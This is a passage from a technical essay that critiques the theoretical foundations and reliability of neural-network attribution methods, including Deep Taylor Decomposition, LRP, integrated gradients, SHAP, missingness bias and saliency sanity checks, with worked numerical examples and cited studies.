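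$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. With a root at zero that has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input. The reason is simple. At each layer the method differentiates an expression like $w_i (a_i - \tilde{a}_i)$, and a fixed root disappears when differentiated, which leaves the ordinary gradient. Fixed roots would be a sensible choice, since one search per linear region would be enough. But one motive for DTD was to get away from noisy gradients, and with fixed roots it goes straight back to them.

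The root can also depend on the input, but this allows too much freedom. Suppose the two inputs of the example neuron are themselves neurons, with activations $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. If the first input's root value is fixed at 0.5, its relevance is $2(a_1 - 0.5)$, which equals 1 and depends only on $a_1$. If the root value is $0.5\,a_2$ instead, the relevance is $2a_1 - a_2$. This still equals 1 but also depends on $a_2$, so the next expansion can assign some of the first neuron's relevance to the second neuron's inputs. With a root value of $0.5 + 50(a_2 - 1)$, the relevance is again 1, but its dependence on $a_2$ is fifty times as strong as its dependence on $a_1$.

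These three choices give the same root and the same scores at the actual input. They differ only in how the root would move if the input changed, but they can lead to completely different maps one layer down. DTD doesn't restrict how the root moves. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the framework can justify any explanation, and they call such a theory "clearly insufficient".

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would not fix the derivation either. It would remove the boundaries between regions, so a root could lie anywhere, but each layer's expansion would differentiate the previous one again. A network with $n$ layers would then produce derivatives of order $n$, and nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

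Practitioners use only a handful of rules, never the bizarre roots that the third result allows. But the framework didn't single out those rules, and they differ even on whether an input counted for or against the output.

### Do the usual rules meet the condition?

The proofs do not rule out that the standard rules still find roots in the right region. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network with three layers, ten inputs and ten units per layer. Its weights were random and its biases were zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues had proposed. They drew 1,000 random inputs, calculated the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If the gradients differ, the root is in the wrong region. Their scores agreed with those from Captum, a widely used library, to within $10^{-8}$.

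None of the four rules tested (LRP-0, gamma, $w^2$ and z+) kept all its roots in the right region. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and the share in the right region may be even lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. For the same rule, 13.85% of the roots gave exactly the same network output as the input, so they can't explain that output.

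Sixt and Landgraf set out only to refute the claim that the rules always satisfy the theorem, and one network is enough for that. It doesn't show how often the condition fails in trained networks. They expect worse results in deeper networks because there are more regions, but they didn't measure this, and the exponential growth in regions is a worst case. A map whose root lies in the wrong region may still be accurate, but Taylor's theorem no longer justifies it, so believing it requires other evidence.

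Non-positive biases help less than Montavon and colleagues supposed. They wanted such biases to guarantee a root at zero. But if the example neuron has a bias of $-0.5$, it is switched off at $(0, 0)$. That point is a root because the output there is zero, but the gradient is also zero. An expansion around it therefore gives both inputs a relevance of zero, even though the neuron's output at $(1, 1)$ is 0.5.

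For networks with no biases, one root point is certainly valid. Samek and colleagues note that shrinking the whole input towards zero never leaves its linear region. In the limit this gives gradient times input, with scores that sum correctly. They advise against this root because it is so far from the actual input that the map contains "spurious negative relevance scores". For the example neuron the map is $(2, -1)$, and the negative score isn't obviously spurious, since the second input lowers the output. Whether or not they are right about large networks, they are rejecting the root that best satisfies the theorem because of the maps it produces.

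### Does better guidance help?

LRP's developers have since changed their advice about which rules to use. The original DTD paper applied z+ to every layer except the first. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) still present LRP as theoretically justified by DTD, but they choose a rule for each layer to get good explanations. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Montavon and colleagues recommend a mixture of LRP-0, gamma and LRP-epsilon (a variant of LRP-0 with a small constant in the denominator for stability). Their reasons are practical, such as suppressing spurious variation and spreading relevance more evenly. In a passage that Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues advise users to study how the network's layers behave and to find out which kind of explanation people understand most easily.

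This is reasonable advice for someone designing a visualisation. People have to be able to read a heatmap, and different layers do different jobs, so one rule need not suit them all. Samek and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, so they don't attempt an axiomatic one.

However, the advice about understandability makes the derivation's problem worse, because it favors maps that look plausible. Suppose a network that grades skin lesions relies partly on the ruler that doctors place beside suspicious ones. One propagation rule gives a map that highlights the ruler, and another gives a map that highlights only the lesion. A dermatologist may well find the second map easier to understand. DTD supplies a root point for either rule, so it can't correct that choice.

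Rules based on layer properties could do better if someone fixes them in advance. If a recipe such as "z+ in the early layers, LRP-0 in the last ones" is applied to every network regardless of how the maps look, the user can't adjust anything. The recipe could then fail on a new network, so a record of successes would be evidence for it. That evidence would be just as strong if someone had found the recipe by trial and error instead of deriving it.

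The developers' criteria for a good heatmap also conflict. The original paper requires that it contain no negative scores, which amounts to assuming that nothing in the image is evidence against the prediction. Samek and colleagues want scores with meaningful signs, so that a tree could count against "urban" in a classifier of city scenes. The z+ rule can meet only the first requirement, because it never produces a negative score when it starts from a positive output. It is therefore unsuitable for finding out what counted against a diagnosis, however well it fits the theory.

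### A second derivation of the same rules

The problem with LRP's theoretical basis goes beyond Taylor expansions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses game theory instead. In its game, two players travel backwards through the network from the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or picks a route onward, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The paper proves that, under certain equilibrium strategies, the weight of the paths through each neuron reproduces a whole family of LRP rules for ReLU networks.

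This family, called alpha-beta, multiplies the positive contributions by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. On the example neuron it gives $(\alpha, -\beta)$, which is $(1, 0)$ for $\alpha = 1$ (the z+ rule), $(2, -1)$ for $\alpha = 2$ and $(3, -2)$ for $\alpha = 3$. DTD had justified only the z+ rule and left the general rule as an open problem. The new theorem covers every rule in the family, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

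The z+ rule now has at least three theoretical origins, because it also turned out to be identical to Excitation Backprop, a method based on random walks through the network. Yet Sixt and colleagues found that the rule's maps don't depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Having three derivations doesn't triple the evidence for the rule, because each can start from assumptions that lead to it. *Playing the Network Backward* describes its games as "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", and a network's architecture doesn't determine which game to play.

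In the paper's experiments too, matching the theorem did not determine which version did better. On the vision model ViT-B/16, the version that exactly matches the theorem placed about 51% of its attribution on the object, while a version with altered settings, which the theorem no longer covers, placed 71% there. In a second test, the researchers deleted pixels in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the model's output dropped. The exact version did better than the altered one on this test, with 6.97 against 7.48 (lower is better), though other LRP rules beat both.

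### LRP for transformers

DTD's rules were made for stacks of ReLU neurons and don't cover two operations in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and the one most people now want to explain. First, a transformer's attention layers combine information across tokens (words or pieces of words) as a weighted average, with weights computed anew for every input. Second, other layers rescale the activations to a standard range.

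Attention multiplies a weight by a value, both of which depend on the input, and a first-order expansion handles such products poorly. If the weight and the value are both 1, expanding around the root $(0, 0)$ assigns nothing to either. Expanding around $(1, 0)$ gives all the credit to the value, while expanding around $(0, 1)$ gives it all to the weight, and both expansions are exact. So choosing a root point here also means choosing whether to explain what a token contained or why the model attended to it.

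Published methods differ on this choice. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, Ali and colleagues' 2022 method holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the values, as the root $(1, 0)$ would. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also send relevance back through the calculation of the weights. If a model picks out the right word because of a cue elsewhere in the sentence, the first method may miss the cue's role in directing attention.

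Transformer versions of LRP keep DTD's layer-by-layer procedure, the idea that total relevance should stay constant, and a similar shortcut. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses the AttnLRP rules to score tokens, follows Achtibat and colleagues in assuming that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its output. The paper stresses that relevance "is neither created nor destroyed" on its way to the input, whereas gradients can shrink or explode in deep networks.

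Some implementations make the link between LRP and gradients explicit. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP for forecasting models in a single backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. The modifications apply at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers, and they account for any difference between these scores and plain gradient times input.

The LRP rules are still changing. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied them only inside the attention blocks and left out the blocks between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the existing rules omitted the relevance that belongs to a token's position in the text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the individual operations that the software records when it runs a model, so nobody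 has to write new rules for each architecture. The label "LRP" alone therefore doesn't identify which version of the calculation produced a map.

Researchers have mostly defended the transformer rules with experiments. Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and found it more faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* tested AttnLRP against its own game-based method on ViT-B/16 with 565 images. AttnLRP did best in the pixel-deletion test, scoring 6.43 against 8.08 for the plain gradient. This is stronger evidence than a good result from AttnLRP's designers because it comes from a competitor. AttnLRP placed 64% of its attribution on the object, compared with 71% for the game-based method. Still, AttnLRP has three adjustable settings, and the researchers chose their values by trying combinations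 on a separate set of 50 images.

Other checks compare LRP with the effect of an actual change to the model or its input. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to help find which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour. The direct way is to replace one part's activation with its value from another input and see how the output changes. This takes too long to do for every part of a large model, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. RelP replaces the gradients with LRP's coefficients and reports more faithful estimates with a similar amount of computation. The effect being estimated is defined independently of LRP, so anyone can check an estimate by making the replacement. The results don't always favour LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) concerns cases where LRP's results differ from the effect of removing one input at a time.

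In biology, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used such a test to choose its method. The models take gene activity in a single cell as input. The researchers ranked genes by their attribution scores, masked them in that order and measured the effect on the models, using separate sets of cells for the ranking. They also compared different propagation rules. They adopted LRP because it scored highest on all the architectures they tried.

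## When the computed map is not the quantity that was derived

DTD's main problems are that the root point can be chosen freely at every neuron and that its assumptions fail even in small networks. IG and SHAP avoid both. Once the user chooses a baseline for IG, or a way to represent absent features for SHAP, the formula normally has a single value. But software often returns only an estimate of that value, and sometimes it computes a different formula.

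### Sampling and integration

For an arbitrary model, computing the exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the $n$ features, and there are $2^n$ subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so software groups the pixels into patches, samples the subsets, or does both.

Grouping features into patches changes the game whose Shapley values are computed. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with absent features set to zero, each feature gets one third. If the first two features form one patch, the patch gets one half and $x_3$ gets the other half, so the score of $x_3$ rises only because the other two were grouped.

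Sampling does approximate the original answer. One estimator adds the features in random orders and averages each feature's contributions. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the feature added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so an estimate from 100 orders typically misses the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05. With 10,000 orders, which take a hundred times the computation, the typical error is 0.005.

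Checking that the scores sum to the right total does not catch this error, because the contributions in each sampled order already sum correctly. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, samples subsets instead of orders and fits a linear formula to the results. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it imposes the correct total as a constraint on the fit. With either method, a map computed from far too few samples therefore passes the check. To detect the error, users have to rerun the estimate with new random samples and see whether the ranking changes.

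The same check is more useful for IG, where the sum over points on the path can be inaccurate. Suppose one feature moves from 0 to 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 while the feature goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The slope is 100 there and zero elsewhere, and the true score is 1. Fifty evenly spaced points are 0.02 apart, so at most one lands on the steep stretch. The estimated score is 2 if one does and 0 if none does. With 1,000 points, about ten land there and the estimate is close to 1. Errors in different features can cancel, so doubling the number of points to see whether individual scores change is also useful.

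Extra integration points can't help if the path runs along a kink in the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$. The two features are equal all along the path, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so IG is undefined. Software returns numbers anyway, because by convention it treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. Writing the function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives attributions of $(0, 1)$, while writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives $(1, 0)$. These results violate the axiom of implementation invariance, but the theorem covers only cases where IG exists.

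Near-ties between inputs can make IG scores unstable even when the calculation is exact. At $(1, 0.99)$ IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, and at $(0.99, 1)$ it gives all of it to $x_2$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that ReLU and max functions can make IG hypersensitive to the input in this way. It also proves a limit on how fast the scores can change for models whose gradient changes gradually.

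### One applicant, two baselines

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula $f = 2 x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is income in tens of thousands of dollars and $x_2$ is years in the current job. An applicant who earns 50,000 dollars and has spent eight years in the job scores 18, and the explanation of that score depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for income | Score for years in job |
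|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no years in job | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Average applicant: 40,000 dollars, 3 years | 11 | 2 | 5 |

Income matters more relative to zero, but years in the job matter more relative to the average applicant. Both maps satisfy all six axioms. Because the model is linear, IG and the Shapley value give the same numbers, with no estimation.

IG multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel in an image scores zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird. A TensorFlow tutorial suggests averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline. In a linear model, though, that average equals the map from a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels score zero instead.

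Other researchers average over many training images, or use blurred or noisy versions of the input as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase as a possible baseline for a sentence. Lundstrom and colleagues show that averages over a set of baselines satisfy their own versions of completeness, symmetry and the other axioms. So the axioms don't determine how many baselines to use, or which ones.

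### What the repaired theorems settle

The dispute over IG's uniqueness hasn't changed this. Lundstrom and colleagues found that later claims by Xu and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi misapply the cost-sharing theorem in the same way as the original claim. They also noted that the standard argument that completeness implies sensitivity works only if unchanged features score zero, which isn't guaranteed when a path doubles back.

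The axiom added to repair the theorem still allows any method that averages attributions over paths that never double back, such as the Shapley value, so it does not single out IG.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needed further axioms to single out IG. One of their theorems considers only single paths that never double back. It requires symmetry and scores that stay the same when a feature changes scale, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another theorem fixes how a method must divide credit for products of powers and adds a continuity condition. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives two thirds to $x_1$, which enters the product twice, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call an equal split naive, but someone might prefer it because the output is zero unless both features are nonzero.

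These theorems, published in a journal in 2025, give IG a sound derivation, but they all take the baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### Two ways to remove a feature

SHAP users must also choose how to represent an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses a conditional average of the model's output, taken over inputs that share the known features' values. KernelSHAP instead replaces absent features with values from the data, ignoring the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists KernelSHAP among the methods that estimate something other than what they define. The third premise, that the software computes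 the derived quantity, clearly fails here.

The difference can be large. In a hypothetical hospital, a nurse and a doctor each record whether a patient has a fever, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two entries always agree, and half the patients have a fever. Model A outputs $x_1$ and ignores the doctor's entry. Its output is 1 for a patient with a fever and 0.5 on average, so that patient's scores must sum to 0.5.

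Under the conditional definition, either entry alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each entry comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.25, even though the model never uses $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero conditional score. If the program draws absent features independently, its draw of the nurse's entry doesn't depend on the doctor's, and the scores are $(0.5, 0)$.

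But drawing the entries independently means running the model on patients who have a fever in one record and not in the other, and no such patients exist. Model B computes $x_1 + 4x_1(1 - x_2)$. It matches Model A for every real patient, because the extra term is zero whenever the entries agree, but it outputs 5 for the impossible input $(1, 0)$.

| | Independent drawing | Conditional drawing |
|---|---|---|
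| Model A | $(0.5, 0)$ | $(0.25, 0.25)$ |
| Model B | $(1.5, -1)$ | $(0.25, 0.25)$ |

The doctor's entry now appears to count strongly against the output, only because of how Model B handles a patient who can't exist. Training data gives no information about that behaviour. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a "catch-22".

Janzing and colleagues defend independent drawing. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set those inputs and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as independent drawing does. On this view, SHAP should use KernelSHAP's shortcut instead of the conditional expectation in its definition, so estimating that expectation more accurately makes SHAP worse.

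They tested this on linear models and took the correct score to be the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Independent drawing came closer to that score on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. This is weak support, because in a linear model independent drawing gives the same formula, apart from estimation error.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) provides better evidence from a loan experiment whose measure of success doesn't come from the Shapley value. The experiment changed applicants' features in the order that SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the rankings came from independent drawing than when they came from conditional drawing. This favours independent drawing for a person who wants to change the model's output.

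An auditor may instead want a conditional score, which can reveal that a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Independent drawing always gives race a score of zero if the model doesn't use it directly. *Null importance* (2026) defines such notions separately. A feature is causally null if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged, whether or not the feature is statistically associated with the outcome.

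Conditional scores also depend on which features the auditor includes. If the output is the product of two independent coin flips, $x_A x_B$, each feature gets a score of 0.375 for the input $(1, 1)$. If the data also contain an exact copy of $x_B$, the formulas in Kumar and colleagues' paper give $x_A$ a score of 0.417, and $x_B$ and its copy 0.167 each. A protected attribute's score can therefore drop by more than half even though the model behaves as before.

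Drawing features independently can be deliberately exploited. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

### Missingness bias

With images and text, software often replaces removed parts of the input with a placeholder, such as a black patch, which may not resemble anything in the training data. If this pushes the model's predictions towards particular classes, researchers call the effect missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured it on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two sets of medical questions,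 and the tree-based model XGBoost for three tables of patient data. They replaced varying fractions of each input with black patches, a dummy word or the feature's average value.

The model correctly classified one brain scan as showing a tumour. After the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches, it classified the scan as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. An explanation method that compares outputs before and after such masking would count the irrelevant patches as evidence for the tumour.

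The paper measures the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classes predicted for altered and for intact inputs, where zero means no shift. On the chest X-rays, the divergence was 0.17. If a model split intact images evenly between two classes, a divergence of 0.17 (with natural logarithms) would mean that it put about 78% of the altered images in one class.

Some of that shift may be legitimate, since a scan with most of its patches missing contains less evidence of a tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely, so lost evidence probably does not explain all of it.

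Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds a linear adjustment to its class scores. They fit the adjustment separately for each fraction of the input removed, so that the prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction for the intact one. With four classes, each fit has only 20 parameters. On the chest X-rays, MCal cut the divergence to 0.009, compared with 0.027 after retraining the model on altered inputs. Retraining did better on the brain scans. A single adjustment for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

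MCal clearly reduces the skew, but it is less clear that it makes explanations more faithful. It is always fitted to reproduce the original prediction, even when the missing patches contained the tumour and "healthy" would be a reasonable answer. Sridhar and colleagues report that on brain scans, the patches LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the adjusted model's confidence when shown alone. But they had fitted the adjustment to preserve predictions when patches are missing, so even a poor ranking might score better on this test.

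*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) deals with a related fault, in which a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy when explanation methods alter the inputs. It proposes a recalibration method called ReCalX.

### What more computation can fix

Defenders of IG and SHAP can reply that these errors are measurable, and that approximate readings alone are no reason to reject a scientific instrument. This reply is sound for sampling and integration errors, because both shrink with more computation and a user can stop once the conclusion no longer changes.

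Conditional scores are harder to fix. Kumar and colleagues point out that computing them exactly requires knowing $2^n$ different distributions, so a user needs more data or a good model of how the features are related, not just a faster computer. Missingness bias doesn't shrink with more samples, because averaging more skewed predictions gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed value. Reducing it requires a better replacement for the missing features, or a change to the model or its outputs.

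More computation cannot settle which baseline, grouping of pixels or method of removing features to use. A user can compute the map under several reasonable choices and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. In the loan example, this supports the conclusion that both features raised the score, but not that income mattered most. Even then, exact Shapley values may mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases where they rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

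## Maps that barely change when the model's last layers change

A map distorted by too few samples or a poor baseline still depends on the whole model. But some methods, such as DTD's z+ rule, return almost the same map whatever the network's last layers compute, even though they follow their formula exactly. Those layers determine whether the answer is "cat" or "dog", so such a map can't explain that answer.

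### The randomization test

If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a map, randomized the weights, recomputed the map for the same image and measured how similar the two maps were. In the cascading version, they randomized the output layer first and worked down towards the input, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

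A companion test corrupts the training data instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized the labels and does no better than chance on new images. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after training on shuffled labels, it could not be showing how scans relate to diagnoses.

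The verdict depends partly on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used three measures:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated orders. They computed it both with the scores' signs and on absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, the spread and the pattern of two maps, patch by patch. Identical maps score 1.
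- A third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods appeared not to change at all, even when every layer was random.

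Part of that result came from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps for Guided Backpropagation and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both failing methods identical when early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomized the last layer of VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier. So the method does depend on the model, but hardly at all on the part that determines the predicted class.

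Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, and the two can look strikingly similar. In a network with a single convolutional layer, this happens because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky, so every pixel there gets the same gradient, but at the edge of a bird's wing the pattern changes and so does the gradient. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random, and a viewer who expects the bird to matter will mistake its outline for an explanation.

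### Maps in which only the signs change

With much of Inception v3 randomized, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird, and their absolute scores stayed very similar to the original ones. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply gradients by the input (for IG, by its difference from the baseline), which explains the outline. Suppose four pixels have values $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. If the trained network's gradient is $(0.5, -0.3, 0.8, -0.6)$, gradient times input gives $(0, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$. A random gradient of $(-0.2, 0.7, -0.7, 0.9)$ gives $(0, 0, -0.7, 0.9)$. Without signs, both maps show the same bright shape on a dark background, even though each bright pixel counts for the answer in one map and against it in the other.

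Sundararajan and Taly therefore objected that a fair test of IG has to use signed scores, and found that IG passes such a test. The objection is sound, since the sign is part of what IG computes. But many programs display absolute values, so users need to check whether theirs keeps the signs. Without them, the picture shows only the magnitudes, which barely change under randomization, and omits the signs, which do change.

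Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the method instead. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the classes' scores at each pixel. A positive score stays in the map only if no other class has a higher one there, and a negative score stays only if no other class has a lower one. In a random network with 1,000 classes, each class is equally likely to have the most extreme score at a pixel, so about 99.9% of the map goes blank and the method passes the test. In a trained network, the predicted class usually has a much larger score than the others, and the method keeps enough pixels to make a recognizable map. Filtering out pixels that support every class equally is sensible, but a method whose maps go blank for random networks passes the test almost by construction, so passing is weak evidence that it keeps the right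 pixels for a trained network.

### One map for every class

Sixt and colleagues ran a more direct check without changing the trained network. They compared the saliency map for the correct class's score with the map for a randomly chosen class's score on the same image. They used 200 ImageNet images and two networks, VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. Most of the methods they studied modify backpropagation, meaning they send a score backwards through the network using rules other than ordinary differentiation. These include DTD, LRP with the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation.

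For most modified methods the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one image of a cat and a dog, the z+ rule produced visually indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The cascading randomization test split the methods into the same two groups. Among the modified methods, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes those differences backwards.

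The z+ rule fails for a mathematical reason. Each layer divides the relevance of every upper neuron among the neurons below, and a matrix describes the division. Suppose a layer has two upper and two lower neurons, with the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the left column, the first upper neuron sends 80% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20% to the second. The right column gives the split for the second upper neuron. In this example, the upper neurons stand for "cat" and "dog", each with an output of 1, and every layer has the same matrix for simplicity.

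| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.80, 0.20)$ | $(0.40, 0.60)$ | 0.40 |
| 2 | $(0.72, 0.28)$ | $(0.56, 0.44)$ | 0.16 |
| 4 | $(0.675, 0.325)$ | $(0.650, 0.350)$ | 0.026 |
| 8 | $(0.6669, 0.3331)$ | $(0.6662, 0.3338)$ | 0.0007 |

Each step replaces the two maps with weighted averages of the previous two. An average lies between the things averaged, so the maps move closer together at every layer and soon barely depend on the relevance that entered at the top. The product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Sixt and colleagues prove this for products of non-negative matrices under mild conditions, and their simulations show that the convergence is exponentially fast.

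In a real network, the matrices differ from layer to layer and depend on the image, so the map still changes with the image and the early layers. Changing the last layers can only rescale the map or flip its sign. Software normally rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

The cause is the absence of negative entries. If a rule allows them, the matrix might be

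$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its columns also sum to 1, but their first entries differ by 2 after one layer, by 4 after two and by 16 after four. The maps for "cat" and "dog" move apart, but their scores grow to 8.5 and $-7.5$, which still add up to 1. Sixt and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they gave negative contributions enough weight in LRP's alpha-beta rules, the maps stopped converging and became noisy. With the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, the maps still converged.

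DeepLIFT avoids the convergence because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they pass back through the network. To check this explanation, the researchers built a version of DeepLIFT that keeps the two separate, and it converged. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It cuts off negative signals at every ReLU unit and is no longer a simple product of matrices. Gradient times input, IG, Grad-CAM and SHAP avoid the convergence because they use ordinary gradients or treat the model as a black box.

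DTD's derivation does not prevent this problem and even contributes to it, because its ban on negative scores makes the z+ rule's matrices non-negative, so the theorem applies. The maps in the table for $A$ also satisfy completeness, since each sums to 1.

Researchers overlooked the problem partly because most images in the standard collections contain a single object, and a map that outlines the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. The defect may do little harm in some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain and where local features of a scan can be enough to predict the diagnosis. The defect matters more to a radiologist who wants to know why a network chose pneumonia over a collapsed lung, because both diagnoses would come with the same map.

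### A partial repair

LRP's developers knew about the insensitivity to class and addressed it by mixing rules. A composite scheme by Kohlbrenner and colleagues uses LRP-0, which allows negative relevance, in the last, fully connected layers, and z+ or another alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. With this scheme, maps differ between classes, and randomizing VGG-16's weights changes its maps.

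The repair works only in the layers that use the signed rule. Sixt and Landgraf explain that the z+ rule produces a fixed pattern for the convolutional layers, which the layers above can only brighten or dim. If the last convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid of locations, the class being explained can change the brightness of 64 squares, but not the pattern inside each square. The map may therefore show that "dog" depends on the left half of a picture and "cat" on the right half, but if the dog's ears and fur lie in the same square, it can't show which of them the network used to recognize the dog.

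How much the composite scheme helps also depends on the architecture. In ResNet-50, a layer near the top averages over all locations, so the backward pass starts with the same values at every location. The next few convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 and quickly mix the whole image. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite scheme didn't prevent convergence in ResNet-50.

Another repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the four-layer example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map leaves $(0.026, -0.026)$. A program that stretches this result to full contrast will show a clear difference between the classes, but only by magnifying the small difference that remains after the maps converge.

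This behaviour still appears in new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant called SplitLRP on VGG-16 by randomizing the last three fully connected layers. The maps from before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an HOG similarity of about 0.99. Applying its rule only from a later layer onward made the maps more sensitive.

### The dispute over visual questions

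Supporters of LRP could point to a benchmark in which its maps did very well. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) generated 10,000 pictures of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". A network that answers correctly must have used the part of the picture that shows the sphere, so the researchers know where a good map should put its relevance. They trained a 12-layer network, which answered 93.3% of test questions correctly, and measured the share of each map's relevance that fell on the right object.

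The scores in the table below come from simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column gives the results of the randomization tests that Adebayo and Sixt and their colleagues ran on other networks.

| Method | Share of relevance on the right object | When the last layers are random |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+ in all hidden layers) | 0.85 | Map barely changes |
| IG | 0.71 | Signs change, outline stays |
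| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | Map barely changes |
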